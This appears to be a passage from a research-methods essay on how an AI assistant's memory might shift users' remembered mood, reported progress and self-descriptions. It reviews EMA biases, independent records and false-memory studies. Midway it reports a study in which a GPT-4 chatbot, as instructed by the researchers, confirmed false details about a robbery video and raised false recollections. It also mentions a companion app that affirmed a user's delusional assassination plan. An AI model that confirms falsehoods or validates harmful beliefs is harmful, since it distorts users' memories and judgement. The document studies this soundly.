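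In *Memorable meals* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2021), 103 people, mostly young women, used their phones for eight days to report in the moment how happy they were with what they ate. The happiness they remembered immediately afterwards differed from these reports by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.53). Their worst eating experience predicted what they remembered, but their best and last did not. Mood may work differently, but if people also judge a week's mood largely by its worst day, an assistant that keeps mentioning that day could strengthen the effect. Or it might add little, since they would remember that day anyway.

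*Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* reports a clear difference between average daily ratings of emotions over a week and end-of-week recollections in a sample of more than 1,600 people. Researchers running a trial of an assistant's memory should therefore expect a difference in both groups and test whether the assistant changes it.

### The recall gap

The recall gap is a person's remembered average for a period minus the average of their momentary reports from it. A negative gap means they remember the period as worse than they reported at the time. The table gives three imaginary results, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

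| Result | Group | Average momentary mood | Remembered mood | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only recollection falls | With memory | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| | Without memory | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Both fall | With memory | 54 | 52 | −2 |
| | Without memory | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Recollection moves closer | With memory | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| | Without memory | 60 | 52 | −8 |

When only recollection falls, the effect of the assistant's memory on the gap is −8 − (−2) = −6. Memory has lowered remembered mood by 6 points and left reported momentary mood unchanged. This would be good evidence that the assistant changed how users look back on their week rather than how they felt during it. It wouldn't show that they are wrong about the week in every sense, because someone asked for an average may instead rate the week as a whole, and reasonably give one terrible evening more weight than its share of the hours.

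When both fall, momentary and remembered mood are each 6 points lower with the assistant's memory on. A trial with only an end-of-week question couldn't distinguish this result from the previous one, because remembered mood is 6 points lower in both. A natural explanation is that the assistant's memory made users feel worse, for instance by reminding them of their problems during the day. Response shift could also explain the lower ratings, since EMA doesn't stop people's standards from changing.

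The gap itself is less sensitive to a change in standards. Let *M* be the average momentary rating, *R* the remembered rating and *s* a shift that affects both equally. Then

(*R* + *s*) − (*M* + *s*) = *R* − *M*.

A shift in how people use the scale cancels out of the gap between remembered and momentary mood only if it affects both ratings equally. Suppose that halfway through a month of prompts, people start rating the same mood 6 points lower. Their momentary average falls by 3 points because half the reports came before the shift, while the rating they give at the end falls by the full 6. The gap changes by −3 even though their recollection hasn't changed. A one-week burst of prompts leaves less time for such a shift.

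In the last case, the assistant's memory brings recollection closer to the momentary reports, as it might if the assistant reminds a gloomy user of her good days. Positive and negative gaps can cancel when averaged, so researchers should also compare the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign. Unreliable momentary averages inflate that figure, more so in whichever group answers fewer prompts.

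### Can momentary reports miss a real change?

The claim that felt mood didn't change is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed rumination, the habit of dwelling on negative thoughts, in four trials of meditation apps with 412 participants. After the programme, the groups differed by 0.37 standard deviations on ordinary questionnaires but by only 0.14 in momentary reports. Improvement on the questionnaires was not significantly correlated with improvement in the momentary reports (0.03 in the younger samples and 0.20 among adults).

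Participants may have exaggerated their improvement when they looked back, as the students in Conway and Ross's study-skills programme did. But Webb and colleagues also found that change was measured less reliably by the momentary reports (0.50 to 0.77) than by the questionnaires (0.71 to 0.90). The two methods also measured slightly different things. One common questionnaire covered what people generally do when they feel sad, while the prompts covered rumination at or near the time. Improvement on either measure predicted improvement in depression, so the changes on both were more than random error.

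Researchers running a memory trial should therefore use the same words and scale for the momentary and remembered questions. They should also report a range for the effect on felt mood. If the estimate is 0 but the data are compatible with anything from −4 to +4, a fall in felt mood could still explain much of a 6-point fall in remembered mood.

A one-week burst may also be too short to detect the assistant's main influence. Webb and colleagues cite research suggesting that people start to rely on general beliefs about themselves, as well as on particular events, when they recall a time somewhere between three and seven weeks back. An assistant's summary, such as "you've had a hard spring", seems closer to a general belief than to a particular event. One burst could therefore run for 28 days with two prompts a day and end with a question about the whole month, although a longer burst gives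 standards more time to change.

### Why the assistant shouldn't ask the questions

A separate app can ask everyone the same question about their mood, at times unrelated to their chats with the assistant. If the assistant asked instead, one with memory might ask "Are you still feeling low about work?" where one without it would ask "How are you feeling?", so the two groups would be answering different questions. The assistant would also reach people only when they chose to open it.

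The answers must also stay out of the assistant's memory. Suppose the teacher's ratings are stored there, and on Sunday the assistant mentions that her mood averaged 60 this week. When the app asks her an hour later to rate the week, she says 60, and her recall gap is zero. Users whose assistant has no memory would get no such reminder, so the trial would be testing the effect of reading a mood diary back to users, which ordinary assistant memory doesn't do.

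Researchers can keep the mood survey app and the assistant on separate accounts and ask participants not to paste their scores into the assistant. Some participants will still tell the assistant that an app keeps asking whether they are sad, and the assistant may save that. Researchers could search the logs for such remarks to see how often participants make them.

### When a companion names the feeling

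PAIR is an emotional-support companion designed for a different purpose, with the mood questions built in. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 people used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. Their other paper, *PAIR* (2026), covers the same deployment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

In each session, users described an event and rated how pleasant, how activated and how in control they felt, from 1 to 9. Meanwhile, a model estimated the same three ratings from the description, but the software hid the estimate from users so that it couldn't influence them. The companion then talked with them for about ten turns, exploring what had happened, acknowledging the emotion and suggesting something to do. Afterwards, users rated their feelings again and scored how well PAIR had understood them.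 Those who gave a score of 4 or below out of 7 were asked for a correction.

Withholding the estimate is worth copying, but it protects a rating only from the interpretation in that session. By the second week, users had already read many of PAIR's descriptions of their feelings. Fourteen of the 19 users described cases in which PAIR had inferred a feeling or its cause when they hadn't used an explicit emotion word. One said that it could identify her emotion even when she had no words for it. That may be helpful, but it could also lead people to adopt the assistant's descriptions as their own.

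Users wrote a correction in only 4.0% of sessions, even though PAIR's initial estimates missed users' own pleasantness ratings by 1.2 points on average and its estimates of activation were only weakly related to theirs (*r* = 0.24). Quan and colleagues found almost no relation between the size of these errors and how well understood people felt. Participants never saw the estimates, so they were judging the conversation, and a sympathetic reply can feel right even when the estimate behind it is inaccurate.

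Of the 44 corrections, 15 concerned the emotion itself, including its strength. Pleasantness fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions with a correction and rose by an average of 0.56 in the others. The difference was also clear among the 12 people who had both kinds of session (*p* = 0.005). Users seem to have written the corrections after the second mood rating, so writing them probably didn't cause the fall. Being misread may have spoiled the conversation, or people whose day was going badly may have been harder to satisfy.

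Some users changed how they wrote to PAIR. One woman softened her wording because she found that PAIR exaggerated her feelings, while another user began to state emotions outright because PAIR's replies were too flat. Chat logs therefore can't replace momentary reports, since a researcher who scored mood from the chats would have recorded the first woman as calmer even if her mood hadn't changed.

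PAIR also had to retain corrections until the next conversation. After each evening session, software compressed PAIR's memory to at most 150 words and kept only the two most recent corrections. Six participants said that their feedback had carried over, while nine said that corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. The evening schedule may also explain why one woman, in a later session, had to repeat what she had told PAIR that morning. In a longer study, a memory with few corrections could mean that its descriptions are accurate or that users have stopped correcting them.

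Across all sessions, pleasantness rose by 0.53 points from before the conversation to after it. It rose by 1.34 among people who started at 4 or below and fell by 0.11 among those who started at 7 or above. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on their own, and the study had no comparison group. Quan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparisons with unguided journaling and with a version that has no memory. They also acknowledge that the later ratings may reflect how the conversation framed the event.

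### What randomization balances, and what memory can disturb

Repeatedly asking people about their mood introduces its own errors. Random assignment makes these errors similar in the two groups at the start, but the assistant's memory can later make some of them differ between groups.

People may give higher ratings the first time they answer a question, especially about unpleasant feelings. *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (Shrout, Stadler and colleagues, 2018) showed this by randomizing when people started. In one of its four experiments, most of the law graduates kept a diary for 44 days around the bar exam, while some answered for the first time a week after it. Most of these late starters were on holiday by then, yet they reported 0.84 standard deviations more morning anxiety than the diary keepers did that day. *Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues) later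 found higher first reports in larger online samples. But *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (Cerino, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) analysed seven ecological momentary assessment (EMA) studies with a wider range of ages and found combined effects of only −0.05 to 0.14.

Randomization balances this error between groups in the opening week because nobody has used memory yet. Adding a practice day and excluding it from the analysis is an easy precaution. The error may not be balanced in later bursts. If first reports are high again after a three-month break, users who regularly discuss their feelings with an assistant may show a smaller rise because the questions seem less new to them. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* warns that such patterns could alter estimated effects even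 in studies with a control group.

Answering repeated questions can also change people, which researchers call reactivity. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, participants became clearer about their emotions over the study, regardless of how often they were prompted. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of people with suicidal thoughts, positive and negative mood neither rose nor fell systematically as participants answered more prompts. Both results could hold, since people may get better at naming their feelings without the feelings themselves changing.

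Reactivity alone shouldn't create a difference between groups that answer the same prompts, but it could hide one. A user who has just reported her mood 28 times has her own impression of the week, so the assistant's remarks may influence her less. Researchers can check this by giving a random half of each group only the end-of-week question. If the assistant's memory lowers remembered mood by 6 points among those users and by 2 points among users who also get the prompts, the prompts have reduced the effect by two-thirds.

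Missed prompts are a greater danger because mood may affect who answers. Participants in Businelle and colleagues' study completed 83.8% of prompts, and neither the schedule nor the number of prompts per day made a significant difference, but people with current depression completed fewer. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 Europeans answered only 63.4% over nine days, with lower rates at weekends and later in the day. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, a review, reports an average of 79% but says a new study might expect anything from 49% to 93%. Excluding participants from the analysis can also inflate published rates, and *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* found that 13 of 48 studies of adolescents and young adults had excluded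 some.

Suppose users feel 65 at four-fifths of the prompts and 40 at the rest, for a true average of 60. If they answer every prompt in a good mood but only half of those in a bad one, their recorded average is

(0.8 × 65 + 0.1 × 40) ÷ 0.9 = 62.2.

If both groups do this, the error cancels. But users with memory may be more likely to turn to the assistant when they feel low, and because they are already holding the phone, they may answer every prompt. Their recorded average is then 60, and memory appears to have lowered felt mood by 2.2 points when it only changed which prompts they answered. Researchers can't observe users' moods at the prompts they miss, but they can compare how often each group misses prompts and check whether a low rating makes someone more likely to miss the next one.

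Prompts that arrive just after a chat cause a related problem. The average rise in pleasantness after a PAIR conversation would be about 6.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If 30% of answers in the memory group but only 10% in the other came soon after a chat, a rise of that size would put the groups 0.2 × 6.6 = 1.3 points apart. That difference is real if people feel better after chatting and the memory group chats more, but misleading if people in that group just answer more prompts while holding the phone, or repeat the assistant's description of their mood. Researchers can use chat logs to find how long before each answer the last conversation ended. They should report the results by that interval but keep all the answers in the main analysis, because memory may affect how often people chat.

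After enough prompts, people may also stop thinking about the question. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that response times in a sample of 706 adults fell by 32% over a week. Most of the fall came in the first nine prompts, so practice may explain much of it. The paper also cites a study in which suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. If inattention grows equally in both groups, it mostly makes a real effect harder to detect. But a user who types 60 every time because she thinks of herself as "usually fine" is no longer reporting a feeling, and if she got that phrase from her assistant, even her momentary reports reflect the assistant's description of her.

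## How can self-reports be checked against independent records?

If an assistant's phrase can shape even a momentary report, researchers need something to compare the report with. An independent record is evidence about a user that doesn't depend on what the user remembers or what the assistant says. One example is a running watch's count of a user's runs, as long as neither she nor the assistant sees the count before she answers.

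### Finding a record for each claim

| Self-report | Possible record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm keeping up with my course" | Grades, submitted assignments | Anything the course doesn't assess |
| "I've been training regularly" | Watch data, gym check-ins | Sessions without the watch |
| "I've been sleeping badly" | Sleep data from a ring or watch | How rested the person feels |
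| "I practise most evenings" | A housemate's account | Evenings when the housemate was out |

Records can only check answers to questions that have a right answer, such as "How many runs did you complete in May?" They can't check answers to "How well has your training gone?" because two people can judge the same month differently. Both questions are still worth asking. If users whose assistant has memory report the same number of runs as users whose assistant doesn't, but rate the month lower, the assistant's memory has probably changed how they judge their runs rather than how many they recall.

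For some kinds of progress, researchers have to create the record. The guitarist could record himself playing the same piece at the start of the study and at month six, and teachers who don't know which recording came first could rate both. Students' grades are easier to get, but they are as rough a measure here as in Conway and Ross's study-skills experiment.

Researchers should ask people who know the user about events they witnessed, rather than for their opinions of the user. For example, the housemate of a user who is learning guitar can say on how many evenings she heard him practise. Her opinion of his progress is less independent, because he may have told her that he is "struggling with barre chords", a phrase he got from his assistant.

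Mood has no equivalent record. If a man reports feeling low during a week when he slept well and saw his friends, nobody can look up how he felt to verify his report. Physical measurements are only a partial check. Heart rate rises under stress but also when someone climbs stairs, and Shimgekar and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a weak link between bodily and emotional responses to stress.

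Their own study of stress-support chatbots shows the difficulty. Among participants who wore a ring, heart rate averaged 76.4 beats per minute during chats and about 80.5 in the hours before and after. The chats may have calmed the participants, but the analysis didn't adjust for activity, so they may just have been sitting down. Over the four weeks, the same people reported less stress on a questionnaire, while the ring classified more minutes of their days as highly stressed than it had at first. The ring also classified more minutes as highly restorative and may still have been adjusting to its wearers, so these results don't show that the questionnaire answers were wrong.

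### Twelve runs, reported as fifteen or ten

Where a record exists, it can show whether memory makes people's reports more or less accurate. Suppose every user in a trial completes 12 runs in May, according to their watches. Users whose assistant has no memory report 15, perhaps because they count some runs they planned but skipped. Users whose assistant has memory report 10, perhaps because it has reminded them of bad weeks.

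| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Runs recorded | 12 | 12 |
| Runs reported | 15 | 10 |
| Signed error (reported − recorded) | +3 | −2 |
| Absolute error (ignoring the sign) | 3 | 2 |

Users with memory report 10 runs and users without it report 15, so memory has caused a substantial drift of 10 − 15 = −5 runs. Yet the reports from users with memory are slightly more accurate, differing from the watch records by 2 runs rather than 3. Without the watches, researchers would have found the drift and might have taken it as a sign that memory distorts how people see themselves.

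The signed error shows that users gave themselves too much credit when the assistant had no memory and too little when it did. Which error is worse depends on the person, and someone prone to despair may be better off with an error of +3 than with one of −2.

Like recall gaps, signed errors can cancel out, so researchers need to calculate each user's absolute error before averaging. If half the users with memory had reported 6 runs and the other half 18, their average signed error would have been zero, even though each user would have been wrong by 6 runs.

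The example assumes that memory doesn't change how much people run. In general, write *X* for the number of runs completed, *Y* for the number reported and *E* = *Y* − *X* for the error. Then

drift = *Y*(with) − *Y*(without) = [*X*(with) − *X*(without)] + [*E*(with) − *E*(without)].

The first bracket is the change in what people did, and the second is the change in their reporting error. In the example, the drift is 0 + (−2 − 3) = −5. Suppose instead that the assistant's reminders get people to run more, so that users with memory complete 14 runs and report 15. The drift is then 2 + (1 − 3) = 0. A trial that compared only the reports would find no effect, even though memory had made people more active and their reports more accurate.

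### How far do people stray without an assistant?

Errors like the +3 are common even without an assistant's influence. Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996), in *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, checked 3,220 grades that 99 college students recalled from high school. The students correctly recalled about 89% of their As but only 29% of their Ds, and most of their errors raised the grade. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a D can hardly be misremembered as something lower.

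Students who recalled fewer grades correctly were no more likely to err in their own favour than students who recalled more. The researchers concluded that wishful thinking doesn't cause the forgetting. People forget a grade for ordinary reasons, then guess based on the grades they usually got, and the guess tends to be flattering.

In *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008) asked 276 alumni to recall their college grades between one and 54 years after graduation. The alumni recalled 3,025 of 3,967 grades correctly (76%), and 81% of the wrong grades they gave were too high. They forgot more grades as time passed, but the bias toward higher grades appeared soon after graduation and then stayed constant. Alumni were more often right when they felt sure, but their confidence was unrelated to how flattering their errors were.

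An assistant with memory could interrupt this process by supplying the forgotten fact before the user fills the gap. A student whose assistant has stored "User got a D in chemistry" may describe her year less favourably and more accurately than she otherwise would. If her self-ratings fell during a memory trial, the assistant's memory might have corrected an ordinary bias, or the assistant might have stored the D and none of her better grades. Researchers would need her full transcript to tell which.

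People are also poor at reporting how much they do something. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined studies that both asked people how much they used phones, social media or other digital media and logged their actual use. Across 66 comparisons, reports and logs correlated at only 0.38, which means differences in logged use accounted for about 14% of the variation in reported use. In 49 comparisons of averages, the reported average was within 5% of the logged one in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. The pooled estimate was 21% too high, with an uncertainty range from 6% too low to 54% too high.

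Self-reports can correlate closely with logs and still get the amount wrong. In one unusual study of 45 people, the correlation was 0.87, so people who used the medium more generally reported more use. But they reported an average of 73 minutes, compared with 4 in the logs. A memory trial should therefore report the size of errors in runs or hours as well as correlations.

Runs should be easier to count than minutes on a phone, because a run has a clear start and end. Parry and colleagues explain that people have most trouble reporting frequent behaviour that is woven into the rest of the day. They also cite a study that is more worrying for a memory trial, in which the size of the error was related to people's well-being. If memory changes how users feel, it may also change how accurately they report what they did, even if the assistant never mentions those facts.

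### A chatbot that created false memories

These studies show errors that people make on their own. To show that a chatbot can add to those errors, researchers need to know exactly what happened, and the simplest way is to show everyone the same event. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 200 people watch a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of a shop robbery, which served as the independent record.

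The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which included a false detail. One of these five was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group answered in a written survey, another to a chatbot that only read out the questions, and the third to a chatbot running on GPT-4 that also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details, and it often added reasons why they mattered.

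| What came before the memory test | False details accepted at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed errors | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each percentage is the average share of the five false details that participants accepted, not the share of participants who were misled. The last two rows are the most relevant to assistants because the questions were the same and only the comments differed. Those comments raised acceptance by about 10 percentage points. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, read that this didn't match the chatbot's records, and later reported seeing a tattoo.

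The false memories induced by the commenting chatbot lasted the week, as Chan and colleagues emphasize. But people who had never answered a misleading question also made more mistakes by then, so the gap between them and the chatbot group shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 points.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a software test, but it showed that a chatbot's comments can change what people report about an event they saw. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the false details and told the model to endorse them, while an assistant's memory mostly restates what the user has said. The closest everyday counterpart is an unsupported memory entry, and about 4% of the ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues examined were unsupported. Participants also had no stake in the robbery and no other source of information about it, whereas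 a runner knows a good deal about her own month.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) extended the result to written material. They had 180 people read an article and then either do nothing more, read an honest or misleading summary, or discuss the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than the misleading summary. Several of the same researchers ran both experiments, so the second isn't an independent replication.

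A chatbot that only asks questions can improve later recall. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had 90 people witness a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered simple questions from a chatbot, a third answered a human interviewer, and a third answered no questions. In a full interview a week later, those who had used the chatbot recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 38.2 for those who had answered no questions. Their accounts were also slightly more accurate (88.9% correct against 85.2%). On this evidence, an assistant that asks "How did the run go?" on the same evening may make June's report more accurate, whatever it later does with the answer.

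A changed report may not reflect a changed memory. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic experiment that involved no AI. People saw a car accident, then read misleading statements from other witnesses about a traffic sign, which made them less likely to name the right sign. In a further experiment, participants had four options and bet points on their answers, so they no longer gained by guessing what the researchers wanted. The effect persisted but was smaller. Similarly, a user may remember 12 runs but report 10 because she assumes her assistant has kept better count.

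The number of false memories researchers find also depends on what they count. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* discusses an experiment in which researchers tried to persuade adults they had once been lost in a shopping mall as children. Coders who read the participants' accounts classed 35% as full or partial memories. Of the participants themselves, 52% believed the event had happened, but only 14% said they remembered it. Researchers can easily add this distinction to a memory trial. After a user reports that she had a bad spring, they can ask whether she remembers particular bad runs or only believes there were some.

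### When the assistant has read the record

In all these experiments, the researchers kept the record to themselves. Many people would rather give it to their assistant, which could then base its advice on their actual runs and sleep. Shimgekar and colleagues tested this in MEM-STRESS, where one of the two chatbots received data from the participant's ring. Software compared the previous day with the participant's average and wrote statements such as "increased by" a certain percentage, which the chatbot worked into its replies. The chatbot mentioned activity in 71.8% of sessions and sleep in 68.0%.

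Participants completed a ten-question stress scale that runs from 0 to 40. Average scores fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The researchers estimate that stress fell by 2.3 points more with ring data (range 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The ring group also started higher, so some of its fall may have happened because high scores tend to move back towards the average. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and with only 30 people in each, the study could reliably have detected only a large difference.

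The reports about the ring are more useful here. In the final questionnaire, 48.1% of respondents in the ring group mentioned problems with the sensor or tracking. The ring logged one participant's runs as swimming and gave another the wrong duration for his rides to the office. The chatbot could also misread correct data. One participant complained that it called her sleep bad on nights when she had slept well and the ring had given her a high score.

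These two kinds of mistake need different checks. The researchers kept the raw ring data in an archive that the chatbot never read directly, so anyone can compare its remarks with the archive and find nights that it misread. They read 15 sampled conversations closely and found no statement about the body that the data didn't support, which suggests that misreadings were fairly rare or that the sample missed them. But this comparison can't catch a run that was recorded as a swim, because the archive contains the same mistake.

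Feeding the ring's data to the assistant also makes the ring a less reliable check on what users say. Suppose a woman sleeps seven hours a night, but her ring records five because it counts some restless sleep as time awake. Without the assistant's remarks, she reports seven hours, and the researchers count an error of +2 hours. If the assistant tells her several times a week that she is short of sleep, she reports five. The researchers then count no error, although her report is now two hours too low.

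Even when the ring is accurate, a match between its data and her report doesn't show how well she remembers her nights. She might agree with the ring because she noticed how she slept, or because she read its data that morning. To check her sleep reports independently, researchers would need a second device whose data went to neither her nor the assistant. Shimgekar and colleagues propose giving rings to the comparison group as well. This would let them compare sleep and heart rate between the groups, but the ring still wouldn't be an independent check in the group whose chatbot quotes its data.

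The ring may also have given people a new way to explain how they felt. One participant wrote that the chatbot helped him understand why he was stressed and that it "showed in my physical metrics". The ring group used somewhat more words about the body and health (1.76% of what they wrote, against 1.45%), though some of these words may have been replies to a chatbot that had raised the subject. Interpreting an accurate measurement could also require the user's own account. When the chatbot connected another participant's higher activity and lower recovery with strain, he disagreed and explained that he had been travelling with his partner.

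### What can go wrong with the record

A record that the assistant never sees can still mislead researchers, most simply through recording errors. For example, phone logs may count an app running in the background as active use, according to Parry and colleagues. If a watch misses one run in ten for everyone, both groups will seem to exaggerate by the same amount, and the comparison between them is still fair. Before the trial, researchers can have some participants run a known number of times and check how many of those runs the watch records.

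*Selective recording* is a more serious problem because the assistant's memory can affect it. Suppose users in both groups each complete 12 runs and report 12. Users whose assistant has no memory forget their watch twice, so it records 10 runs and they appear to exaggerate by 2. In the other group, the assistant remembers to ask about their running data, which reminds them to wear the watch, so it records all 12. Memory then appears to have made self-reports more accurate, even though both groups reported correctly. Researchers can compare how many days each group wore the watch, and treat a day without data as unknown rather than as a day without a run.

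Users may also *consult the record*. A runner who opens her watch app before answering will report the right number whether or not her assistant has memory. If users whose assistant has memory do this more often, perhaps because it keeps asking for figures, they will seem to remember better. It therefore makes sense to ask for the number without warning, tell people not to look it up, and ask afterwards whether they did. A bonus for accurate answers would discourage users from deferring to the assistant, but it would also encourage them to look up the number.

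Users may do best to look at the independent record themselves. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people a true summary of a police incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident. Watching body-camera footage largely prevented this, as did actively looking for mistakes in the report. An assistant that linked its remarks about someone's running to data from their watch might offer similar protection, but researchers would then need another record to test whether it did.

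Tracking can also change behaviour, because people who know that a watch is recording their runs may run more. Like repeated mood questions, tracking can hide an effect of memory even when both groups are tracked, since someone who sees her weekly totals has less need for an assistant's impression of her month. Researchers could hide the totals until the end of the study.

### Subtracting the record or modelling it separately

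The obvious way to use a record is to subtract it from the report and analyse the difference, as in the example of the 12 runs. But a difference contains the random errors of both measurements, while much of what they have in common cancels out. If the two vary equally between people and their random errors are unrelated, then

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*),

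where *r* is the correlation between report and record, and reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that isn't random error. Suppose the report has a reliability of 0.8, the watch has 0.9, and they correlate at 0.7. The difference then has a reliability of (0.85 − 0.7) ÷ 0.3 = 0.5, so half the variation in users' apparent errors is noise.

This noise doesn't bias a randomized comparison, but it means the trial needs more people. It is a bigger problem when researchers ask who makes the largest errors. Suppose everyone completes 12 runs and reports 12, but some people's watches record only 8. Those people appear both to run less and to exaggerate by 4, so it looks as if the people who run least exaggerate most. Several studies cited by Parry and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much people used media, and this effect could explain part of that relationship.

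The alternative is to keep the report and the record as separate variables. Let *Z* be 1 for users with memory and 0 for users without it. Researchers can then fit

report = *a* + *b* · *Z* + *c* · record + *d* · (*Z* × record) + error.

Comparing difference scores assumes that *c* is 1 and *d* is 0, so that each extra run on the watch adds exactly one run to the report in both groups. The fuller equation estimates both values from the data. Suppose that reports follow 9 + 0.5 × record without memory and record − 2 with it.

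| Runs recorded | Reported without memory | Error | Reported with memory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | +7 | 2 | −2 |
| 12 | 15 | +3 | 10 | −2 |
| 20 | 19 | −1 | 18 | −2 |

With equal numbers of users in each row, the average errors are +3 without memory and −2 with it, as in the first example. But the average shift of −5 combines a shift of −9 among users who ran 4 times with a shift of −1 among those who ran 20 times. Everyone's reports drifted towards a typical month without memory, but were always two runs below the record with it. Memory therefore made reports much more accurate for users who ran 4 times and slightly less accurate for those who ran 20 times.

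The fuller equation also has weaknesses. Random errors in the watch data lower the estimated slope, so with a reliability of 0.8, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.8. If the assistant's memory makes people wear their watches more consistently, the slope could rise without any change in how well they remember their runs. If the assistant's memory leads some people to run more, comparing users with the same number of runs means comparing different kinds of people, the same problem that arose when comparing conversations of equal length.

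Researchers can avoid the last problem in the main analysis by treating the report and the record as separate outcomes. In the example, memory lowered the average report by 5 and did not change the average record, and each estimate would have its own range of uncertainty. To test whether memory has the largest effect on people who run little, researchers can group users by how many runs they completed in the month before random assignment, since memory can't have affected those runs.

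## How can a change in how people describe their identity be measured?

Researchers can count how many runs someone completed, but no record will show whether she is "someone who gives up easily". Even with a full list of the courses, jobs and training plans she has abandoned, she would still have to decide which of them matter. This makes identity harder to study than progress, which researchers can check against a record, or mood, which people can at least report as they feel it.

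Describing oneself in a new way can also make the description true. Someone who starts calling herself a runner may enter races she would otherwise have ignored, and by autumn her watch data may show that she runs regularly. People also revise their view of themselves for good reasons. A nurse who has always thought of herself as shy may conclude, after months of talking through her week with an assistant, that she speaks up readily at work and is quiet only among strangers. If she wouldn't have reached this view without the assistant's memory, it counts as memory-driven drift, but it may also be a considered judgement.

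### What a conversation partner adds

The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, distinguishes facts about oneself from how one interprets them and from self-narratives, the stories people build about who they are and who they are becoming. People rarely build these stories alone. Osler's sister, for example, would agree that Osler is bossy but might doubt her if she said she was quiet. Reactions like this can correct a self-serving story or add something its teller had missed. Other people can also limit a story, as when relatives keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes and make it harder for her to see herself as an adult.

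A chatbot can play a similar part because, unlike a diary, it replies. If someone describes an uncomfortable conversation at work and the chatbot tells her she was brave, she gets an interpretation she might not have come up with herself. Osler worries that users will defer to such interpretations because they experience the chatbot as something like a person but also trust it as an impartial machine. She also worries that users have too much control and the chatbot confirms whatever story they prefer. In her most extreme example, a man later diagnosed with psychosis believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika companion reassured him of his abilities. Police arrested him in 2021 over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

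Osler thinks a chatbot is poorly suited to telling people about experiences they have forgotten. An assistant with memory is better suited because it can remind the nurse of what she typed last winter, which may help her. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records can support people during depression, for instance by showing that earlier low periods passed. But Osler adds that someone with years of records from a long depression might struggle to form a new story about being content. In a trial, that would appear as less change among users whose assistant has memory, so researchers should look for descriptions that persist as well as new ones.

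Users may not know what changed them. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), people with AI companions described a gradual shift in how they saw themselves. One felt more confident but couldn't tell whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it.

### Lists, ratings and life stories

| Measure | Sample item | What it captures |
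|---|---|---|
| Twenty Statements Test | "Who am I?", answered twenty times | The words people choose for themselves |
| Self-concept clarity scale | "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another" | How clear and consistent people's self-image is |
| Trait ratings | "How well does 'organized' describe you, from 0 to 100?" | Where people place themselves on fixed traits |
| Coded life story | "Tell the story of your life" | Themes such as achievement or closeness to others |

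The Twenty Statements Test suits a memory study best, because a phrase that a user picked up from an assistant can appear in their answers. Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland introduced the test in 1954 and, according to Le Moyne College Library's *Link to the Twenty Statements Test and Background Information*, gave it to 288 undergraduates in Iowa. Respondents get twenty numbered blanks and are told to "just give twenty different answers to this question" as if answering themselves (quoted in Bettinghaus, 1966, *A Reliability Test of the Twenty Statements Test*). They have 12 minutes to write whatever comes to mind, in any order.

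Coders then sort the answers. *Sixty years of asking "Who am I?"* (Musil and Preglej, 2015) describes a widely used scheme with four categories: physical facts, social roles, feelings and habits, and universal statements such as "I am a living being". A later version separates traits tied to a situation ("talkative in the classroom") from traits that stand alone ("honest"). If the nurse mentions being quiet in meetings and the software saves "User is quiet", she may eventually drop "in meetings" too. Researchers could detect this change by counting how many of the traits she lists are tied to a situation.

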